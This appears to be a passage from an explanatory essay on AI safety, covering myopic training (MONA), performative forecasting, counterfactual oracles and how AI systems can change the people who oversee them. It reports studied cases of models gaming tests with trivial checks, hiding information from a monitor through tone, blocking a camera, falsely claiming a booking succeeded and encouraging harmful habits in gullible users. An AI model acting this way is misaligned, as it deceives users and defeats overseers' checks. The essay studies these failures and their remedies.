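Path-specific objectives apply the same idea to agents that act over many steps. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt divide the world into ordinary features and delicate ones. Delicate features, such as a person's political beliefs, are hard to write a good reward for, and deliberately influencing them can easily do harm. The agent's score includes only the effects of its actions that don't pass through delicate features. To compute it, engineers estimate how the delicate features would have developed under some default behaviour and score the agent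 as if those features had developed that way.

In the example of political posts, suppose calm users click on apolitical posts 60 percent of the time. An ordinary agent compares 80 percent with 60 percent and chooses political posts. If users would have stayed calm under the default, an agent with a path-specific objective compares 50 percent with 60 percent and chooses apolitical posts.

Such an agent still responds to changes that it had no reason to cause. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe a robot going to get an ice-cream cone. A person standing beside a river blocks the short path, which is worth 10 points. The long path is clear but worth only 1 point because the ice cream melts. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as a delicate feature, the agent takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some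 other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it has no preference about where the person is.

In their rerun of the news simulation, path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in readers' interests, with little loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw.

The method therefore needs delicate features to be stable, meaning that an agent with no motive to change them is unlikely to do them much harm by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a stable feature to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut even when used as a mallet. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, because these beliefs already withstand influence from many directions.

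Path-specific objectives also exclude any reward that comes through a delicate feature, even if it is harmless. Engineers have to decide what counts as delicate, which is partly an ethical question. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure the effects along each path, so engineers need further assumptions or a simulator. For a medical superintelligence, they would have to simulate how doctors, patients and laws would have developed without it.

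### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Myopic training removes the incentive to change later inputs without any such simulation, but a purely myopic agent may be useless for long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combined myopic training with advice about the future. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An agent in ordinary reinforcement learning learns to increase the sum of its present and future rewards. At step $i$, a MONA agent learns to increase only

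$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what happens. If she thinks that writing a plan now will help later, the agent earns approval for the plan, even though its training ignores the later reward.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards. It can still have an incentive to influence the approval it gets for its current step, for example by misleading the overseer about that step.

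In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, but nothing checked whether the tests covered the task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same. Its code scored well on these tests but badly on good tests it had never seen. The training method MONA used the same rewards but didn't let the reward for the code influence how the model wrote tests. The model trained this way had a lower measured score but did better on the unseen tests.

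In another experiment, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then make a decision from its own summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never caught this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

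The third experiment was a game in which an agent pushes blocks into a hole. A camera ends the game after the first block, but the agent can use one block to hide the hole from the camera and score twice. Using the original project's data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5 percent of games and MONA led to it in none. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that MONA can also remove the trick from an agent that has already learned it.

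All these results depend on where approval comes from, because approval that depends on results brings back the incentive that myopic training removed. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the actual result of passing the summary to a fixed copy of the model. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the copy to better decisions.

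Heath tested a learned substitute for the overseer in the block game by training a program to predict approval. His best version never hid the hole, but it did the task properly in only 11.9 percent of games, compared with 99.9 percent under perfect approval. He used far less training than the original project, which probably explains much of the gap.

MONA also keeps a system from learning good strategies that people don't understand in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it. MONA doesn't prevent undesired behaviour that takes a single step, such as flattering a user. Farquhar and colleagues regard MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer check, and don't recommend it for present systems.

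### What a planner could see for itself

The agents in the dilemma had a single adjustable number, and they found the incentive only because selection or a statistical accident led them to it. A superintelligence could find such an incentive by thinking about how people score it. For example, it could foresee that the patients it cures will give it generous ratings. Hiding an incentive is therefore poor protection against a system that understands its own training.

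However, a system can detect an incentive without acting on it. One trained with MONA might be able to work out exactly how to influence next year's ratings and still have no goal that involves them. But the proof about MONA describes what the training rewards, and a system may acquire other goals from the same training. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model may pursue schemes that its reinforcement learning didn't encourage.

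Current language models already have some of the abilities they would need to change their own inputs on purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training models to reason with reinforcement learning made them exploit flaws in a task more often, on average, in all but one of its evaluations. OpenAI observed that by the end of such training, some models reasoned at length about whether they were in a test and which behaviour it would reward, and sometimes reached the wrong answer. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* points to evidence that models sometimes choose their behaviour for its effect on later versions of themselves. None of these findings measures how much a model changes its inputs.

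Some evidence points the other way. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gave two language models 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and answering questions about documents, and neither exaggerated its success to get a better score. These were short tasks with an outside check on every answer. An agent that reports on its own work over a long deployment would have more to gain from exaggerating and less chance of being caught.

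Tests of motive are also difficult to design. *Steering behaviour*, an early proposal for detecting non-myopic language models, led to a discussion of models that steer conversations away from offensive topics. A model instructed to be inoffensive would do this whether or not it cared about later turns. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) uses a better comparison. Its benchmark offers agents the same kind of permitted action both when it helps with the task and when it doesn't. If agents take the action more often when it helps, its usefulness is a likely reason.

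Even if every system is trained myopically, people may choose between systems based on their long-term results. Suppose a company trains five medical models with MONA, releases each in a different region and keeps the one with the best ratings after a year. It may keep the model whose patients became easiest to please. The company would then be selecting among its models as population-based training did among the myopic agents in the dilemma, and no proof about the training of a single model would rule this out.

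MONA's dependence on human foresight also becomes a problem as a system grows more capable. The overseer has to recognise which steps are useful, and each step must be too small to do unacceptable harm by itself. Farquhar and colleagues say this could be a severe limit for strongly superhuman systems, and nobody knows how small the steps would need to be. For example, one step might be an order to begin fitting malaria implants, and its effect on clinics might take ten years to appear.

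Finally, a system with no incentive to cause a shift may cause one anyway. The random recommender changed its readers without gaining anything from it. A medical superintelligence might likewise choose the implant only because it ends malaria fastest, and the clinics would still close. A path-specific objective would stop it from closing them to escape scrutiny, but would give it no reason to keep them open. The influences that political beliefs have withstood so far were all much weaker than a superintelligence, so people's beliefs and skills might not remain stable under one.

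## When a forecaster gains by making its forecast come true

Instead of a medical superintelligence that chooses between vaccines and implants, developers could build an oracle, a system that only answers questions and leaves every decision to people. The oracle would still affect the world, because people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. If a trusted oracle announces that a hospital will probably close within a year, nurses look for other jobs, which makes the hospital more likely to close.

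### Whether a published forecast can be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. Two papers from 1954 reached a more hopeful conclusion, one by Herbert Simon on election polls and the other, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, on market prices.

Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will get a share $P$ of the vote. Voters react, and she gets $R(P)$. The forecast is right if $R(P) = P$, and it is then called a fixed point, or a self-fulfilling forecast. The result can't be below a forecast of 0 percent or above a forecast of 100 percent. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 100 percent, the result starts at or above it and ends at or below it. If the result changes continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal somewhere along the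 way. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to forecasts of many quantities at once.

A correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know $R$, which includes how much people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

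There may also be several correct forecasts. This can happen when people copy what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability $p$ of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

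$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

A forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would be correct once the newspaper published it. The bank's finances are the same in each case, so requiring the AI to be honest doesn't determine which forecast it should give.

### Why the score favours a certain future

Suppose the oracle could announce either a 50 or a 95 percent chance that the hospital will close, and that either forecast would come true. Its developers score it by squared error, $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the hospital closes and 0 if it doesn't. When the announced probability $p$ is correct, the expected loss is

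$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The expected loss is 0.25 for the first forecast and 0.0475 for the second. An oracle that minimizes expected loss will therefore announce 95 percent, and the hospital will very probably close. Because the score depends only on how certain the outcome is, a self-fulfilling forecast of 5 percent would have scored just as well, and it would have kept the hospital open.

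Other common scores have the same problem. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster that can't affect the outcome gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probability. Squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both strictly proper. Most research on such rules assumes that the forecaster has no influence on the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption outright in 1956.

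Under every strictly proper scoring rule, the expected score of an honest forecast, plotted against the true probability, is a curve that bends upwards like a bowl. So when a yes-or-no event has several self-fulfilling forecasts, the lowest or the highest always has the best expected score. In the bank example, an AI choosing among the three by expected score would never choose 60 percent.

### Gaining from a forecast that is slightly wrong

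A forecaster may do better still by announcing something that won't be quite true. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, which we can read as whether a pupil passes an exam. Half the pupils come from school A ($X=1$) and half from school B ($X=-1$). The model forecasts a pass with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$. Teachers give more attention to pupils who are expected to do well, so the true probability is

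$$\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$$

Here $\mu$ is the difference that exists without any forecast, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the teachers' reaction. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own use produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

With squared error, the risk in this example works out as

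$$\tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$$

which is lowest for the performatively optimal model, at $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The performatively stable model, where retraining stops, has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the results are:

| Model | $\theta$ | Forecast for school A | Actual pass rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to data from before any forecasts | 0.1 | 60% | 62% | 0.2360 |
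| Stable | 0.125 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 0.167 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The optimal model overstates the chances of pupils from school A and understates those of pupils from school B. This loses some accuracy but also pushes the two schools' results further apart, which makes each pupil's result easier to predict. The gain here is tiny. If the teachers reacted more strongly, with $\varepsilon = 0.35$, the optimal model would forecast 83 percent for school A, while the actual pass rate would be 72 percent.

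The bank example is worse. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a 100 percent chance of a run. Announcing it makes the probability of a run 94.6 percent, so the expected loss is 0.054. The honest forecasts of 10 and 90 percent, which match the probabilities they produce, each have an expected loss of 0.09.

### Changing the scoring rule

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes fails to make a forecaster report a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after people react to it. This can happen even when a change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the actual probabilities and there is only one fixed point. If people's reactions vary smoothly and randomly from case to case, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly right, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

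This happens because accuracy peaks at an honest forecast and is nearly flat around that peak, so a small change to the forecast barely reduces accuracy. But the change also shifts the outcome in proportion to its size, and the forecaster gains if the shift is in one particular direction. A reader of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forum post about the result, suggested that people may be overconfident for the same reason, since confidence can make success more likely.

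The error has a limit. Suppose that moving the forecast by one percentage point moves the true probability by at most $L$ points. With two outcomes and squared error, the best-scoring forecast is then wrong by at most $L$ times its distance from 50 percent. In the exam model, $L$ is 0.2 and the best-scoring forecast is 16.7 points from 50 percent, so the limit is 3.3 points, which is exactly the forecast's error. A forecaster with little influence therefore has little to gain from misreporting, but the limit rises as its influence grows.

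For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the error as small as we like. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. An expert might gain millions of dollars for precision near 67 percent and a few cents near 50 percent. They proved that any rule with the same guarantee must be uneven in this way. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given strength of influence. Even where the two-outcome rules work, they reward one fixed point more than another, so the forecaster could report honestly and still prefer that the bank collapse.

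They suggest changing what the forecaster optimizes. In training, it should adjust its forecast to match the outcomes while treating those outcomes as given, so that it gets no credit for shifting them. Repeated retraining does this, and under suitable conditions it settles on a fixed point. Which fixed point it reaches no longer depends on the score, but can depend on the starting forecast. In the bank example, retraining leads to 10 percent from any first forecast below 60 percent and to 90 percent from any above it. Such a forecaster is safer than one that seeks out certainty, but the bank could still fail because the first forecast happened to be 65 percent.

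Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each possible decision, so that the forecast no longer has to account for how the decision-maker will respond to it. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains why this isn't enough with an example from earlier work, here put in medical terms. Drug A cures half of patients and drug B cures a quarter, and a doctor prescribes whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor chooses A, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it falsely says that A cures only 20 percent, she chooses B, and the forecast for A is never tested. The forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56 because B's results are easier to predict.

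Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and score each by how much it beats the other. A more predictable outcome then helps both equally, so neither gains by bringing it about. The doctor goes by the more favourable of the two forecasts for each drug. If one forecaster understates drug A, the other can report the truth, get A chosen and win. In small experiments, this kind of training also removed manipulation that models had already learned. But the main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and two copies of one superintelligence might make the same mistakes.

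### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a more direct way to stop an oracle from gaining by its influence. Their counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After it answers a question, a random device decides what happens next:

1. Usually, people shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read the answer.
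2. Occasionally, the device hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it.

The oracle's reward is $R = I_E\,S(F,o)$, where $S$ is a proper scoring rule, $F$ is the quantity being forecast, $o$ is the oracle's answer, and $I_E$ is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. The oracle can't gain by manipulating readers, because its reward is 0 whenever someone reads its answer. It does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

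This forecast may be wrong when people do see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When investors saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learns to predict 6, and the company earns 7.8 if investors see that forecast. A forecast of 10.5 would have been self-fulfilling. During training, the error fell to zero on forecasts that investors didn't see, but not on those they did.

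This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want its predictions to stop themselves from coming true, like those of the collision alarm. A counterfactual oracle has no reason to withhold such a warning from the health ministry, because its score doesn't depend on how the ministry responds. An oracle scored on published answers would have a reason to withhold a warning that might or might not stop an epidemic, since publishing it would make the death toll harder to predict.

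The design has other limits, several of which Armstrong and O'Rourke describe. A machine must be able to measure the outcome, and the oracle must be unable to manipulate that machine. Asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. The ministry also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would predict this and forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

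Erasures also do more harm as people rely on the oracle more. A ministry that had planned every vaccination campaign around the oracle's forecasts would sometimes have to manage an epidemic without a forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes avoiding this by having erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning. But then nobody observes a real case in which the answer went unread, so the forecasts are harder to check.

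An oracle asked to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast may also end up predicting a very unusual world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that asking a model to predict from very unlikely conditions can lead it to predict equally unlikely worlds. For example, if we ask what a complete solution to AI alignment published next year would say, the model may conclude that a deceptive AI most likely wrote it. Hiding a forecast is ordinary today, but in a country that had relied on forecasts for thirty years, it might cause a panic, and the oracle would be forecasting the results of that panic.

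### Accurate forecasts that explain nothing

The fixed-point argument from 1954 works only if reactions change without jumps as the forecast changes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* removes this condition by letting the forecaster choose at random between forecasts, as Farina and Perdomo do with models. An efficient algorithm can then always find forecasts that are right on average, even within many different groups of people.

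Such forecasts can still have the highest possible loss. In the paper's example, the event's probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50 percent and one point below any higher forecast, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster that switches at random between 50 percent and slightly above it is correct on average, because the event happens half the time, but its expected squared error is about 0.25. If it forecast 0 or 100 percent instead, the event would happen 1 or 99 percent of the time, and the expected squared error would be only 0.01.

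The paper concludes that a good predictor has to steer events as well as predict them, while Oesterheld and colleagues treat this steering as a danger. They disagree partly about what the loss measures. If the event is a child dropping out of school, forecasts of 0 and 100 percent both have a loss of 0.01, though the first keeps nearly every child in school and the second drives nearly every child out. Someone has to tell the system which outcome people want, and a system that uses this information to choose its forecasts is doing more than forecasting.

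### Which futures a trusted forecaster would select

A language model that learns to predict existing text can't change that text, so its training doesn't directly reward steering. Hudson lists several ways a forecaster could come to steer anyway. It might learn to compare possible answers by the score it expects from each. Companies might keep whichever forecasters score best, as population-based training does. Or a system trained only on past events might keep seeking low error after people start acting on its forecasts. These are arguments about what could happen, and the supporting experiments are small. The arguments are stronger for a superintelligence, which would be better at predicting how people would react.

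The more people trust an oracle, the more futures it can bring about by forecasting them. If nobody believes a forecast, it has no effect, so only one forecast is correct. If everyone believes it, many different forecasts may come true, and a forecaster that minimizes its loss will choose among those with the most certain outcomes. Hudson's worst case is a forecast that leads to people's deaths, since dead people are much easier to predict than living ones. A milder result would be a population with fixed habits that does whatever is forecast. Certain outcomes can also be good for people, since a country that has eliminated malaria is as easy to forecast as one where everybody catches it.

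A forecaster predicts badly in conditions it doesn't understand, so its score gives it a reason to avoid them. This lends some support to the view that a system with foresight would keep the world within the range of its training. But the score covers only the questions that people ask. An oracle that forecasts hospital closures could predict them almost perfectly in a country where every hospital was certain to close, even if no such country appeared in its training data and the doctors, laws and overseers around it had become unlike any it had learned from. Because its forecasts kept coming true, people would see little reason to check them.

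## How a system changes the people who judge it

The argument's fourth premise is that feedback would not repair a superintelligence's failures in time. This could be true because the system has changed the people who give the feedback. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, argued that even an AI that was trying to help could change people in this way.

### Human values in unfamiliar conditions

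Machine-learning models are vulnerable to both distribution shift and adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has deliberately found that the model gets wrong. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. Our judgments of what is good may be reliable only in a small range of situations and almost random outside it.

A helpful AI could easily take people outside that range. It could give them so much power so quickly that their moral thinking couldn't keep up, or invent pastimes far more addictive than video games. If it searched for whatever people like most, it would in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values. Someone might sincerely ask it for a moral argument and get one that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

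Dai also worried about people using their AIs to manipulate one another. An AI can learn to manipulate by trial and error, because it is easy to check whether the target has accepted a new view. Defence is harder to learn, because nobody has a clear measure for telling manipulation from useful information.

In the discussion, one researcher replied that people can reason explicitly, so they can notice that a situation is strange and distrust their first reaction. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in conditions very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas a classifier can fail on an adversarial image that looks almost the same as its training images. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, but both can err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they want to believe. People already fall for cults and conspiracy theories despite this check,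 and he doubted that it would protect them from a much stronger persuader.

Another participant asked how values could be wrong at all, since they are what we judge by. Dai answered that some values are more arbitrary than others. He said a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain has less authority than one with a deep philosophical justification, and a reaction to an utterly alien situation may be more like the first. His answer doesn't settle who decides which values are arbitrary, but the argument about oversight doesn't require settling that. If an overseer's verdict depends on how the system words the question, the verdict is poor feedback whatever her true values are.

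The same participant suggested that a very intelligent, well-aligned AI would see the danger and avoid it. Dai replied that it would face many choices it couldn't settle alone, and that it might not be able to ask people for help without corrupting them. The AI would get little done if it was too cautious, but would cause the harm it was trying to avoid if it wasn't cautious enough. Others thought that researchers who make AI safer step by step could leave this problem to their successors, which is reasonable as long as the successors' judgment is still sound.

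Dai's argument rests on an analogy and combines several changes that can happen separately. A patient may start to want different things, a doctor may lose a skill, and a whole country may come to share one belief.

### Whose preferences should count

Most training methods assume that a person's preferences stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. They write $\theta$ for a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions (earlier sections used the same letter for a model's parameters). An action can change the person as well as the world, so the dynamics become

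$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

A person in state $\theta$ gives each step the reward $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. Engineers who want the system to maximize reward must therefore decide which state's ratings to use.

Suppose an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, and the first exposure would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but afterward he would rate it at +100. Doing nothing scores 0, and the AI maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Showing him the theories at every step totals 0 over two steps, 100 over three and 800 over ten. An AI that plans over three or more steps will therefore convert him, although he would have objected beforehand.

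Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that going by Bob's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that follows this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there while he rates every day at −10. Which preferences count as original also depends on when the AI starts measuring. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the AI will keep him one. Retraining the AI on his latest preferences may not help, since he will ask for more of the same.

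Carroll and colleagues compared eight choices in all:

| Whose preferences count | Cost |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is allowed if the person approves afterwards |
| The person's at the start | Early preferences get locked in, and the later person may be miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help anyone to outgrow them, and may still push people as it pushes Derek |
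| The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI can often do nothing at all |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| One set that the designers choose | The designers must know which set is right |
| Every possible version of the person, all of whom must agree | Doing nothing is often the only option |

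The fourth choice is close to the path-specific objectives described earlier. Existing methods resemble some of the riskier choices. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning mostly earn reward from clicks as they happen, as in the first row. Chatbots usually learn from people's comparisons of finished answers, which is closer to the second row and gives them an incentive to flatter.

Carroll and colleagues assumed that engineers know exactly how a person's preferences would change. Real engineers would have to estimate this, but they couldn't decide which row to choose by improving their estimates.

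### Models that learn whom to mislead

The formal examples show that a system can gain by influencing people, but a real training method might never lead a system to do so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether it would. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with new conversations.

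Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the model to book a flight or a table, but the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it for themselves, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted support for a harmful habit such as gambling, and the model learned to encourage them.

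Most real people would not reward a model for encouraging harmful habits. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the users gullible and gave the model background notes on each user. When only 2 percent were gullible, the model still learned to encourage harmful habits in those users, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible, because it could identify the gullible users from other details.

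The attempted remedies did little, and some made the problem harder to see:

- Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75 percent of the data. This barely reduced the harmful encouragement, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks.
- They had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about its success and instead learned to talk customers out of their trips.
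- Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. With 2 percent of users gullible, the difference from the original model disappeared.

Asking the model for its reasons didn't expose the problem either. When it could reason privately before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They argue that the result matters if a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these models are all weak by present standards.

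The experiments also show less than Dai feared. The model mostly found people whose feedback was already unreliable, and nobody tested whether it could make other people's feedback unreliable. It did persuade more of the undecided simulated users to try something harmful. A much more persuasive superintelligence would not be limited to the gullible 2 percent. In the disease example, the ministry might see excellent average ratings while the system told anxious patients whatever kept them content.

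### Doctors who fall out of practice

An overseer whose preferences haven't changed still needs the skill to spot mistakes. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked at whether doctors at four Polish clinics had lost this kind of skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 the clinics installed an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare how 19 doctors worked without it before and after it was installed.

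In the three months before the doctors had AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. With the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, no better than before they had it.

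Budzyń and colleagues warn that something other than the AI may explain the drop. The patients before and after were different people, although the drop remained after adjusting for age and sex. The doctors were also busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that this extra work might have caused the decline. Rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had started highest, perhaps partly because those rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, though these were rare.

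Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and motivated without the AI's help. If so, the loss might be easy to reverse.

A newer trial supports that reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide was:

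| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

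Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. But they also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline while they used AI elsewhere in their work. That is harder to reconcile with the Polish result, unless those doctors were improving over the three years for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

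Recovering skills after an AI is withdrawn wouldn't help much in a country that couldn't withdraw it, and the ministry's younger doctors have no old skill to recover. *Scientific American*'s *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomised trial at Anthropic that is closer to their situation. In it, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assisted engineers did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which is much of what an overseer has to do.

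That trial measured learning from a single task. The same article describes accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Together, these results make it likely that long dependence weakens some skills, but the size of the effect in medicine is still unknown.

### When everyone learns from the same source

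Overseers can catch errors that others miss, provided they don't all miss the same ones. If three doctors each independently miss 10 percent of a system's errors, all three will miss only 0.1 percent of them. If they have all learned from the system where to look, the share that all three miss could be close to 10 percent.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) study how chatbots might make people's beliefs more alike. They define lock-in as a state in which a population holds confident false beliefs because of feedback loops. In their mathematical model, lock-in results when people and the AI learn from each other and people trust the AI too much.

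Such a loop can create confidence without new evidence. Suppose ten doctors each make one observation about whether malaria implants are safe. The system adds up their reports and tells each doctor the total, which is worth 10 observations. If each doctor treats this as new evidence and adds it to her own observation, her view is now worth 11. The system collects the ten new reports and counts 110 observations, and after another round it counts 1,210. All of that confidence still comes from the original ten observations. If those were misleading, an eleventh doctor who reports a problem will hardly change anyone's mind.

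In simulations, Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of beliefs falls before lock-in, so a fall could serve as an early warning. In WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, they found that the range of concepts shrank around the release of new model versions. They say this only partly supports their hypothesis, and a narrower range of concepts in conversations doesn't show that a population is confidently wrong. The range may also have shrunk because people started using chatbots for different purposes when new versions came out.

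Chatbots seem to influence how people talk even when they aren't using one. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, examined more than a million hours of recorded speech. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people abruptly began using words it favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often in spontaneous speech. The finding shows that one system's habits can spread quickly through a large population, probably without most speakers noticing, although picking up a harmless word like "delve" is much easier than adopting a belief.

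If people get some of their words and beliefs from the system, the text they write also comes partly from it. The system's successors learn from that text, as the next section discusses.

### Telling learning from damage

Tools have always changed the people who use them. Satellite navigation has weakened people's ability to find their own way, but few drivers would give it up. Some tools are also meant to change their users. Carroll and colleagues point out that an educational or therapy chatbot that didn't change people would be useless. Dai thought AI could help people's moral reflection as well as overwhelm it.

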